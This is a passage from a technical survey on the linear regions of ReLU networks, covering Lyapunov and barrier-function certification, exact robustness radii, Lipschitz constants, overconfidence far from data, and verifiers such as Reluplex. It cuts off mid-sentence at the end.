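V is affine on each bounded region, so its value at any point is a weighted average of its values at that region's vertices. If V is zero at the origin and positive at every other vertex, it is therefore positive everywhere else. This works only if the origin is a vertex, which it must be for a valid V. Otherwise, a short line segment through the origin would lie in a single region. V would be affine along that segment and zero in the middle, so it could not be positive on both sides.

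The rate at which V changes along a path is v·f(x). Since v is constant on the region, this rate varies only through the dynamics f. If f is affine there, a linear program can check that the rate is negative. Otherwise, the check is a nonlinear optimisation over a polytope.

Yarbrough and colleagues use a system that Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo constructed:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

It is stable from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that proves this. On the box where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10, however, a ReLU network with four neurons is enough. Take V = |x₁| + 10|x₂|, where each absolute value needs two neurons. The regions are the four quadrants. In the upper right one, the vertices (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10) give the values 0, 10, 100 and 110, so V is positive away from the origin. The gradient is (1, 10), and V changes at the rate

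(−x₁ + x₁x₂) − 10x₂ = −x₁ − (10 − x₁)x₂,

which is negative everywhere in this quadrant of the box except at the origin. The other three quadrants work in the same way.

A path that starts in the box may leave it, so meeting the conditions throughout the box doesn't prove that every such path converges. From (1, 10), x₁ climbs to about 810 before it falls. A path can't leave a set of the form V < c while V decreases, so the proof covers only paths that start in a set of this form that fits inside the box. Here the largest is |x₁| + 10|x₂| < 10, a diamond that fills 5% of the box. Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve usually certifies a larger volume than tools that certify a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which every path converges to the equilibrium. But they mean the volume of the box where the conditions hold, and certifying the box guarantees less about each state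 in it than certifying a region of attraction would.

Vincent and Schwager compute regions of attraction without a Lyapunov function, for networks that output a system's next state. They start with a small set around a stable equilibrium, inside one region, and repeatedly add the states that move into the set in one step. On a region where the next state is Vx + a, the states that lead into a set Cy ≤ d are those with C(Vx + a) ≤ d, which are also linear inequalities. In a test on an oscillator model, the network was a one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, which made the computation 16 times as fast. Their largest example is TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images, with about 100,000 regions.

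### Barrier functions and SEEV

A *barrier function* b proves that a system can stay safe, whether or not it settles down. All states with b(x) ≥ 0 must be safe, and at every state where b(x) = 0, some permitted control must keep the system from leaving this set. The controller can then keep the system in the set forever.

The control condition applies only where b is zero, so a verifier can ignore most of the regions. If the output y of the example network were a barrier function, its zero set would pass through only three of the ten regions, 1010, 1110 and 1111. Berzins describes Analytical Marching, an earlier use of this idea in computer graphics. It traces the surface of a three-dimensional shape from one flat piece to the next.

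SEEV, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts by drawing a line from an unsafe state where b is negative to a safe state where b is positive. Since b is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on that line, so SEEV tests points along it until it finds a region that meets the zero set. It then searches neighbouring regions, using a linear program to discard any that the zero set doesn't reach. In the example network, the line from (0, 2) to (3, 2) crosses the zero set at (1, 2), in region 1010. The search continues to 1110 through (1.5, 1.5), then to 1111 through (3.5, 1.5), and stops. It follows only one connected piece of the zero set, so any separate pieces need their own starting points.

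For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with control u, the condition inside a region with gradient v requires some permitted u to make v·(f(x) + g(x)u) at least zero. If each control can range from −1 to 1, the largest possible value of v·g(x)u is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v·g(x), so no search over u is necessary. A state on the border between regions needs a control that moves it into one of those regions without making b negative. SEEV first tries simple conditions that are enough to guarantee safety, and solves the full nonlinear problem only if they fail.

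Zhang and colleagues also train the network to have fewer regions on the zero set. They group nearby sample states into clusters and add a training penalty that makes the activation patterns within each cluster more alike. Gradient descent can't work with the patterns directly because they change in jumps, so the penalty replaces each zero or one with a smooth function of the preactivation.

For a spacecraft docking problem with six state variables and a network of four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of regions on the zero set from 6,371 to 627 without changing the share of safe states covered. (The paper's text gives 6,218 instead of 6,371, but its table lists 6,218 for the weakest penalty.) With two layers of 16 neurons, the count fell from 204,175 under the weakest penalty to 13,930 under the strongest, and the verifier ran out of time when there was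 no penalty. In a smaller obstacle-avoidance problem, the strongest penalty reduced coverage by about 6% for one network and increased it slightly for the others.

The verifier took 60.1 seconds on a spacecraft network with 4,918 regions on the zero set, while an earlier exact method took 298.7 seconds. On an eight-dimensional system with 3,984 such regions, the verifier took 22.4 seconds. The earlier method and two general-purpose logical solvers, dReal and Z3, did not finish that problem within three hours.

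### Hyperlyve

A Lyapunov function must satisfy its conditions at every state in the domain, so Yarbrough and colleagues can't restrict the search to a zero set. Hyperlyve lists all the regions, checks each one, and returns a violating state from every region that fails. It adds these states to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats until no region fails.

In their first example, the candidate for the Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo system has one layer of eight neurons, which divides the box into 16 regions. Ten of these violate at least one condition. There are only 16 regions because all eight lines pass through the origin; eight lines in general position would divide the plane into 37. Hyperlyve makes the first layer's hyperplanes pass through the origin by fixing the biases at zero, which helps to make the origin a vertex. It therefore matters that the search works outside general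 position.

To check the rate of decrease for nonlinear dynamics, Hyperlyve computes an upper bound on v·f(x) over a small box and keeps splitting the box until the bound is negative or it finds a violation. The proof leaves out states within 10⁻⁶ of the origin in every coordinate, because rounding errors make the condition impossible to check there. The competing tools use larger cutoffs, between 10⁻⁴ and about 0.1.

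Yarbrough and colleagues argue that it is enough for V to decrease in the interior of every region. A path that never converged would have to follow the borders around a level set of V, and a smooth motion can't turn its sharp corners. This works in two dimensions, but in three, V may be constant on a whole flat facet, which has room for a circular path. Suppose that V rises with slope 1 below the plane z = 1 and slope 2 above it. The motion

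ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, ż = −(z − 1)² − (x² + y² − ¼)²

lowers V at every nearby state off that plane, yet circles forever on the plane at radius ½. Requiring a strict decrease on each closed region, including its borders, rules this out. The bounds that Hyperlyve computes appear to cover the borders, so the program's own check is probably stronger than the theorem requires.

Both conditions are *co-NP-complete* to check, according to two theorems in the paper. A single bad state refutes a candidate, but some valid candidates probably have no short proof of validity. Checking positivity takes polynomial time once the vertices of all the regions are known, so its difficulty lies in listing the regions, as the results on counting suggest. Checking the decrease can be hard even within a single region, because maximising a quadratic function over a polytope is hard.

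The table compares Hyperlyve with the fastest of the other tools that Yarbrough and colleagues tried (Fossil, LyZNet and a method by Li and colleagues). Times are in seconds and appear to include training, since a single check of the robot arm takes only 143 seconds.

| System | State variables | Regions | Hyperlyve | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, box of half-width 10 | 2 | 73 | 8.3 | 11.6 (Fossil) |
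| The same, with x₁ up to 100 | 2 | 246 | 19 | 175 (LyZNet) |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 | 318 (LyZNet) |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 | 251 (LyZNet) |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 | none succeeded |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 85 | 7.0 | 2.6 (Fossil) |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 256 | 8.3 | 111 (Fossil, four runs of five) |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 107 | 77 | none succeeded |

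The ten-dimensional result doesn't show that listing is practical for ten-dimensional systems in general, because the epidemic model is unusually easy for this method. Its variables are infection levels between 0 and 1, so the healthy equilibrium is at a corner of the domain, and even a single affine function, the sum of the levels, is positive everywhere else. Networks with 24 neurons and fewer than 300 regions were enough. The robot arm is better evidence of what the method adds, because it has complicated dynamics and none of the other tools could certify it within an hour.

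Yarbrough and colleagues also tested finished Lyapunov functions with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, two general verifiers that ran on a powerful graphics processor. Both use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases only where necessary. Neither could verify the robot arm's function in an hour. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7. For an early, invalid Lorenz candidate, all three programs found a violation in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve found violations in 221 regions within twelve seconds. The programs' times differed most on a nearly valid candidate for the robot arm, which had a violation in only one region. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck reached the time limit.

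## How far can an input move before the decision changes?

A typical image classifier has too many linear regions to list, but answering a question about one image may require only a few of them. An input's *robustness radius* is the size of the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary, so every adversarial perturbation of that input is at least this large. Finding the radius is NP-hard in general, but the local affine map gives a guaranteed lower bound after one pass through the network and, for some inputs, the exact radius.

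### Two distances from one affine map

To move x onto the hyperplane w·z + b = 0, we need a move δ that satisfies w·δ = −(w·x + b). The largest change in w·x that a move of size 1 can produce is the *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖\*. In the l2 norm, the best move points along w, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of w. In the l-infinity norm, the best move shifts every coordinate by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A move of size t changes w·x by at most t‖w‖\*, and the best move achieves this, so the distance from x to the hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

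Each hidden neuron contributes one hyperplane, whose coefficients are the neuron's row v of Vₖ and its entry of aₖ. The numerator is then just the size of the neuron's preactivation at x. The distance from x to the nearest side of its region is therefore

dB = the minimum, over all hidden neurons, of |preactivation| / ‖v‖\*.

The other distance, dD, is to the decision boundary of the local map. Let c be the predicted class. In the local map, c ties with another class s on a hyperplane whose coefficients are the difference between two rows of the output matrix, v_c − v_s. So

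dD = the minimum, over all other classes s, of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖v_c − v_s‖\*.

If a network has a single output and its sign decides the class, dD is |f(x)| / ‖v‖\*, where v is the output's gradient.

### When the distance is exact

Croce and colleagues prove that if dD is at most dB, then dD is the exact robustness radius. Otherwise, dB is only a guaranteed radius, meaning that no smaller move changes the class but the true radius may be larger.

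Every input closer to x than dB lies in x's region, so the network equals the local map there. If dD is at most dB, every input closer than dD keeps the class c, because the local map has no tie that close. The local map's nearest tie, at distance dD, is inside the region or on its border, where the local map is still correct, so the network has a tie there too. If dB is smaller than dD, the class is constant up to distance dB. Beyond that, the network may follow a different affine map, and the true distance to a decision change may be smaller or larger than dD.

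The table gives l2 distances for one input of each kind in the example network. Both inputs are in the region with pattern 1110, where the output is 2x₂ − 3.

| Quantity | At (3, 2) | At (3.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the side for h₁ | 4/√2 = 2.828 | 5/√2 = 3.536 |
| Distance to the side for h₂ | 1/√2 = 0.707 | 1/√2 = 0.707 |
| Distance to the side for g₁ | 5/2 = 2.5 | 6/2 = 3 |
| Distance to the side for g₂ | 2/√10 = 0.632 | 1/√10 = 0.316 |
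| dB | 0.632 | 0.316 |
| Output | 1 | 2 |
| dD | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |
| True robustness radius | 0.5 | 0.707 |

At (3, 2), dD is smaller than dB, so the distance to the decision boundary is exactly 0.5. The nearest point on that boundary is (3, 1.5), where the network outputs 0.

At (3.5, 2.5), the output is twice as large, and the local map's nearest zero is 1 away. But a move of 0.316 is enough to switch on g₂. The network then computes −3x₁ + 3x₂ + 6, which changes more than twice as fast as the local map. It reaches zero on the line x₁ − x₂ = 2, whose nearest point is (4, 2), at distance 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The local map alone therefore overstates the radius by 41%, while dB understates it by more than half.

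Singla and Feizi use the smaller of dB and dD as a lower bound, which they call the *simplex certificate*. For a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, computing it took 0.039 seconds, compared with 12.7 to 20.9 seconds for three earlier methods. They took the earlier methods' times from other papers, so differences in hardware or code may explain part of the gap. But Croce and colleagues found that their own bounds, which use the same two distances, were slightly worse than those of slower methods.

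Pixel values in an image have to stay in a fixed range, and the nearest point on a decision boundary may be outside it. The two distances still give valid lower bounds, but dD is exact for valid images only if that point is itself a valid image.

### Redundant inequalities and zero rows

The formula for dB can include neurons whose inequalities are redundant, so we don't need linear programs to find the facets first. A redundant hyperplane doesn't cut through the interior of the region, so a straight path from x to that hyperplane reaches a facet first or at the same point. Including the hyperplane therefore can't make the minimum too small. For example, (2.3, −0.8) is in the triangle where g₁ and g₂ are off. The redundant line x₁ = x₂ is 2.19 away, while the three sides are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.41 away.

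A program should skip any neuron whose row v is zero. Its preactivation is constant throughout the region, so there is no hyperplane to reach and the formula divides by zero. Dividing a nonzero preactivation by zero usually returns infinity, which doesn't affect the minimum, but 0/0 is undefined and can corrupt it. The formula for dD also divides by zero when the output's gradient is zero. At (2.3, −0.8), for example, the output is −4 throughout the region, so the local map has no decision boundary and dB = 0.30 is the only guarantee.

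### Searching outward from the input

When dB is smaller than dD, we have to look at other regions. Within any one region, finding the nearest input with a different class is a convex problem. We minimise the size of the move, subject to the region's inequalities and the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as c. This is a linear program for the l-infinity norm and a quadratic program with linear constraints for the l2 norm.

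Solving the problem in every region would give the exact radius, but there are far too many regions. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, instead sample 400 or 500 regions, concentrating on those near the best adversarial input found so far. Their attack works on networks with over 2.8 million neurons. It gives only an upper bound on the radius, because a closer adversarial input may be in a region that wasn't sampled.

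To get a proof as well, we can visit the regions in order of distance. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that does this. GeoCert restricts each region to the part where the network predicts the original class, so the decision boundary becomes one of the sides. It keeps a list of sides, sorted by their distance from x.

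1. Put the sides of the starting region on the list.
2. Take the nearest side off the list.
3. If this side is on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region across it, add that region's sides to the list, and return to step 2.

When the search starts from (3.5, 2.5), the list contains the side for g₂ at distance 0.316, the side for h₂ at 0.707 and the decision boundary x₂ = 1.5 at 1. The search crosses the side for g₂ and finds the decision boundary x₁ − x₂ = 2 at distance 0.707. The side for h₂ happens to be equally far away, so the search may open one more region before it stops, but the answer is 0.707 either way.

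The first decision-boundary side to come off the list is the nearest one. If z is the nearest point of the decision boundary, the straight line from x to z either stays within the opened regions all the way to z or leaves them through a side that is still on the list. In both cases the list contains a side no farther away than z, and the search has to take that side before any farther one. For the same reason, the distance from x to the latest side taken off the list is always a guaranteed radius, so an interrupted search still gives a useful bound.

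Here GeoCert has to measure the distance to the side itself, since the rest of the side's hyperplane may be outside the region. This takes one convex problem per candidate side, and there could be one such side for each hidden neuron in every region GeoCert opens. To avoid solving many of these problems, GeoCert first finds an adversarial input. The true radius can't exceed the distance to that input, so GeoCert can ignore any side that is farther away. A quick test on a box often shows that a hyperplane is out of range.

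A bound on how fast the margin changes can also improve the order of the search. Suppose the predicted class leads by a margin m at some point, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the decision boundary is at least m/L away from that point. Adding m/L to the distances used to order the search keeps it from spreading in directions where the classifier has a large margin. The final answer doesn't change, because the margin, and therefore the added amount, is zero on the decision boundary. The table shows the average number of regions Jordan and colleagues had to visit for 50 images of handwritten digits.

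| Task | Hidden neurons | Regions, ordered by distance | Regions, using the margin as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 1s from 7s | 70 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Telling 1s from 7s | 40 | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| All ten digits | 70 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| All ten digits | 40 | 90.3 | 27.5 |

These counts are tiny compared with the number of regions such networks could have, but the networks are tiny too. The 70-neuron network for 1s and 7s, with only ten neurons in its first layer, needed fewer regions than the 40-neuron network, with twenty in its first layer. The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the number of regions needed.

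On the two networks for 1s and 7s, GeoCert took 1.3 and 4.0 seconds per image in the l-infinity norm, and 4.8 and 21.9 seconds in the l2 norm. A mixed-integer solver, which finds exact answers without following the regions, was faster in all four cases. With three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had guaranteed a larger radius for every image. This comparison favors GeoCert somewhat, because the solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. For one image, GeoCert guaranteed a radius of 2.25 and the solver 2.0, but the solver might have proved a radius between the two if it had tested one.

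### Exact Lipschitz constants

The number L in GeoCert's search is an upper bound on a *Lipschitz constant*. The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a set is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different points in the set. For a ReLU network with one output, the constant on an open convex set is the largest dual norm of the gradient among the full-dimensional regions that meet the set.

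A straight line between two points passes through finitely many regions, which divide it into segments. On each segment, the output changes by at most the segment's length times the dual norm of that region's gradient. Summing over the segments shows that the total change is at most the distance between the points times the largest dual norm of any region's gradient. A short move within the region that has this largest norm attains the bound if it follows the direction in which the output changes fastest.

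*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives a corresponding theorem that covers functions with several outputs and functions that aren't piecewise linear. The paper states the theorem for any open set, but the set also has to be convex. For example, a function that is 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero gradient on both, even though its value changes between them. This doesn't affect the paper's algorithm, which works on polytopes, which are convex.

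The steepest of the example network's ten regions is 1111, where the gradient is (−3, 3), so the network's Lipschitz constant is the l2 norm of that gradient, 4.24. At (3.5, 2.5), the output is 2, so the sign can't change within 2/4.24 = 0.471. This radius is larger than dB, which was 0.316, because a Lipschitz bound still holds when the input crosses into another region. At (3, 2), where the output is 1, the same constant gives a radius of only 0.236. But the ball of radius 0.5 around (3, 2) lies within one region, where the *local* Lipschitz constant is 2, and using that constant gives the exact radius, 1/2.

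Jordan and Dimakis compute the Lipschitz constant without listing regions by encoding the forward and backward passes in a mixed-integer program, with a zero-or-one variable for whether each neuron is active. Their method, LipMIP, is exact for the l1 and l-infinity norms. It requires the network to be in general position, because otherwise the chain rule can return a wrong gradient at a kink, and a gradient that is too large would make the computed constant too large.

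LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis prove that even roughly approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, where d is the size of the network's description and c is any fixed positive number.

On small networks, we can measure the errors of other methods against the exact values. The networks in the table have three hidden layers, and one was trained to tell 1s from 7s and the others on artificial data.

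| Method | Type of result | Time on digits (seconds) | Error on digits | Error on artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | Exact | 69 | 0% | 0% |
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | 0.33 | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER (statistical estimate) | No guarantee | 21 | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional switches) | Upper bound | 0.23 | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip (bounds passed through the layers) | Upper bound | 0.002 | +63% | +388% |
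| LipSDP (semidefinite program) | Upper bound | 21 | +114% | +39% |
| Product of the layers' norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% | +997% |

Only exact values and upper bounds of the Lipschitz constant can certify a radius. An estimate that is 63% too high gives a certified radius 39% smaller than the exact constant would allow. The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the network, since LipSDP is one of the worst on the digits and the best on the artificial data. Sampling gradients underestimates the constant in both cases, so it would give radii that are too large.

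Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant during training. It rose under every scheme they tried. Surprisingly, it was higher with a penalty on large weights than without one. Training on adversarial inputs kept it lowest.

Another approach is to compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant and then check whether the bound is exact. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, do this with semidefinite programs, a generalisation of linear programs to matrix variables. These programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers first construct a smaller network with the same outputs near the input of interest.

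### Training for larger regions

The main objection to dB is that it's usually too small to be useful. It is a minimum over all hidden neurons, and ordinary training does nothing to keep their hyperplanes away from the data. Croce and colleagues trained nine networks this way in the experiments that accompany the exactness theorem. The condition dD ≤ dB held for at most 1.12% of the test images, and for none in the three convolutional networks.

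They therefore propose the *maximum margin regulariser*, a penalty that training adds to the usual loss for each training input:

max(0, 1 − dB/γB) + max(0, 1 − dD/γD).

For a misclassified input, dD counts as negative. The constants γB and γD are target distances, and each term becomes zero once its distance reaches the target. Moving only the nearest hyperplane would slow training, so in practice the penalty averages over several of the nearest ones, using fewer as training proceeds.

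The penalty works well with *adversarial training*, which trains the network on perturbed inputs. The table compares ordinary training with this combination for convolutional networks and l-infinity perturbations. The *robust error* is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after the worst perturbation within the given radius. Attacks give a lower bound on the robust error, and certificates give an upper bound.

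| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training: error | Ordinary training: robust error | Combination: error | Combination: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.9% | 74–100% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 9.5% | 96–100% | 14.5% | 26.6–30.7% |
| German Traffic Signs | 4/255 | 7.1% | 63–99.5% | 14.9% | 38.3–38.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2/255 | 24.6% | 91–100% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

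Accuracy drops only slightly on MNIST, but the error on unperturbed traffic signs more than doubles. Adversarial training alone had a lower clean error on all four datasets, but it left a wide gap between the bounds. On MNIST, the verifiers couldn't certify any image, though attacks succeeded on only 3% of them.

The upper bounds in the table come from other verifiers, not from dB. Larger regions help these verifiers because fewer neurons can switch within the permitted radius. On an MNIST network trained without the penalty, a mixed-integer solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified about 1%. With the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

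A separate experiment suggests that enlarging the regions mainly makes robustness easier to prove. Croce and colleagues compared the full penalty with a version that dropped the region term and kept only the dD term. On a one-layer MNIST network, the average certified l2 radius was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 without the region term, but the smallest perturbation that an attack found averaged 1.69 in both cases.

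The penalty also increased the number of exact radii, though very unevenly. For fully connected networks, dD was exact for over 94% of the traffic signs, about 10% of the Fashion MNIST images and at most 0.2% of the MNIST digits. For convolutional networks, it was exact for less than 0.1% of any dataset.

Exact radii, where available, can also be used to test an attack. For 2,330 of 12,630 images on one traffic-sign network, the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations at least 10% larger than necessary, and the worst was 235% larger. An evaluation based on this attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness on those images.

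These results date from 2019 and concern small networks, so they do not show the best certified accuracy possible today. However, the trade-off behind them has persisted. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) reviews existing verifiers and reports that exact methods may take exponential time, while faster ones may produce certificates that are too loose for difficult inputs.

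Alexandr and colleagues replace the ReLU with a power such as t², which gives curved decision boundaries. The exact radius is again a distance to the decision boundary, but a single polynomial equation describes the boundary between each pair of classes, instead of many affine pieces. The difficulty is now the number of critical points, where the distance could have a minimum. They find these points by solving polynomial equations, and the upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

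### Confidence far from the data

Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides exp(f_k) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. The network can therefore be highly confident on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where we might hope for low confidence.

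As β grows, the point βx eventually stays in one linear region. The points βx for β ≥ 0 form a ray, and each region is convex, so it meets the ray in at most one interval. Since there are finitely many regions, one of these intervals must extend to infinity.

In this last region, the scores are βVx + a, so the gap between the scores of classes k and r is

β(v_k − v_r)·x + a_k − a_r.

If class k has the largest value of v_k·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to β, so its softmax probability tends to 1. This fails if two classes tie for the largest value. But if no two rows of V are identical, ties occur only when x is on one of finitely many hyperplanes, which together have zero volume.

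The example network illustrates the theorem and shows why its condition is needed. With a single output y, the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−y)). At (3, 2), this is 0.73. At (10, 0), y is −24, and the network assigns the negative class a probability that differs from 1 by about 4 · 10⁻¹¹. The confidence also approaches 1 far out along every other ray with x₁ > x₂. Along the rays with x₁ < x₂, the gradient in the last region is zero, so the output settles at 6 or −2 and the confidence stays at 0.998 or 0.88. Hein and colleagues consider regions with zero gradient very unlikely in a normally trained network.

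The robustness radius can also grow with distance from the data. At (100, 50), dD is 33.9 and dB is 35.4, so the exact radius is 33.9, almost 70 times the value at (3, 2). A large radius guarantees that the class stays the same around an input, but it is not evidence that the class is correct.

Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but far from the data a ReLU network's confidence still approaches 1, only more slowly. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these distant inputs either, because their confidence is high. In radial basis function networks, whose neurons respond only near particular points, all the scores approach zero far from the data, so the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes.

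As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to make low-confidence predictions on noise images. These images make up half of each training batch, and the loss penalises high confidence on them. They are made by shuffling the pixels of real images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. Penalising confidence only at the noise images themselves still leaves high-confidence inputs nearby. Their stronger method, *adversarial confidence enhancing training*, therefore searches within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence there.

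They report much lower confidence on noise and unrelated image datasets, with similar test error on the original task. This is possible because valid images fill only a bounded cube, where the theorem doesn't directly apply. The new training leaves the network piecewise affine, so if the theorem's condition holds, its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray outside the cube.

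## How do verifiers reach exact answers without listing every region?

Verifiers often have to check only a small set of inputs, such as the images within a small l-infinity distance of one photograph. Many neurons stay on or stay off for every input in such a set, so we know their mask entries in advance. Only the other neurons require separate cases, and good bounds can settle many of those cases at once. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but verifiers can now check properties of networks with millions of weights, which have too many regions for any program to list.

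### Stable and unstable neurons

A neuron is *stable* on a set of inputs if it is on for all of them or off for all of them, and *unstable* otherwise. With k unstable neurons, at most 2ᵏ activation patterns can occur on the set, however many stable neurons there are.

The example network outputs 2 at the input (3.5, 2.5). Suppose we want to prove that the output stays positive when each coordinate changes by at most 0.4. The possible inputs form a box with x₁ between 3.1 and 3.9 and x₂ between 2.1 and 2.9. On this box, an affine function differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.4 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights (their dual norm).

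| Neuron | Preactivation | Lowest | Highest | On the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 4.2 | 5.8 | stable, on |
| h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 1.8 | stable, on |
| g₁ | 2x₂ + 1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | stable, on |
| g₂ | 3x₁ − x₂ − 9 | −2.6 | 0.6 | unstable |

The formulas for g₁ and g₂ hold throughout the box because h₁ and h₂ never switch there. Only g₂ is unstable, so there are two cases. If g₂ is off, the output is 2x₂ − 3, which is at least 1.2. If it is on, the output is −3x₁ + 3x₂ + 6, which is at least 0.6. The lowest output on the box is therefore 0.6, at the corner (3.9, 2.1), and the class never changes.

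In a larger network, unstable neurons in early layers make the exact ranges of later neurons hard to compute, so verifiers use bounds. Interval arithmetic, which passes ranges from layer to layer, gives a lower bound of 4.2 − 1.8 + 2 = 4.4 for g₁ and an upper bound of 5.8 + 2 · 1.8 − 8 = 1.4 for g₂. The output is therefore at least 4.4 − 1.4 − 4 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is loose because it uses h₁ = 4.2 for g₁ and h₁ = 5.8 for g₂, and no input gives both values.

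The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network is written. For example, h₁ is stable on the box, but we could replace it with

5 + ReLU(h₁ − 5) − ReLU(5 − h₁),

which has the same value and contains two unstable neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe Relusplitter, a program that makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function. It turns old test problems into harder ones.

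### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex*. A network can encode a logical formula, as in the proof about networks with more than one region. It has one input per variable and a penalty for each false clause. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the penalty is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the penalties.

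The second output, y₂, adds up each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which is ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). Requiring y₂ ≤ 0 therefore rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input in the unit cube gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A fast verifier for networks with even a single hidden layer could therefore quickly solve any satisfiability problem of this kind.

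The question is no harder than that, because a violation has a short proof. Given the right activation pattern, a linear program can find a violating input. There may be no equally short proof that a property holds. The competition uses 100 networks built in this way from formulas with at most 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a satisfying assignment, and the organisers know which ones, so they can also use the networks to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

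### Reluplex

The direct approach splits every neuron into an on case and an off case, which gives up to 2ᴺ linear programs for N neurons. Reluplex postpones these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that may violate some conditions and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, p for its preactivation and q for its output. The layers give linear equations in these variables, and the only other conditions have the form q = ReLU(p). Reluplex lets the current values violate these conditions too, and fixes the violations as it runs.

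The paper's worked example has two neurons, with p₁ = x, p₂ = −x and output y = q₁ + q₂. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at zero.

1. Raise y to 0.5, because it is too small.
2. Raise q₁ to 0.5, so that y = q₁ + q₂ holds again.
3. Raise p₁ to 0.5, so that q₁ = ReLU(p₁) holds again.
4. Set x to 0.5 and p₂ to −0.5, as the remaining equations require.

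Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The search never had to split on a neuron. (Katz and colleagues describe this network as always returning its input. With these equations it returns |x|, which is the same thing on the interval in question.)

If one neuron needs five repairs, Reluplex splits on it. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable, and a neuron whose preactivation has a positive lower bound must be on. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex can identify the split that caused it and undo several later splits at once.

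Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One property they tried to prove was that the score for "clear of conflict", where lower is better, stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. That is about 37,000 splits per network, whereas each network's 300 neurons have about 2 · 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. On eight easier questions, Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within a second each and failed to solve the other five in four hours. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

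### Mixed-integer programs

We can also leave the unknown mask entries to a general-purpose solver. Let z be a neuron's preactivation, h its output, and l and u valid lower and upper bounds on z. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that h = ReLU(z) exactly when some δ, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

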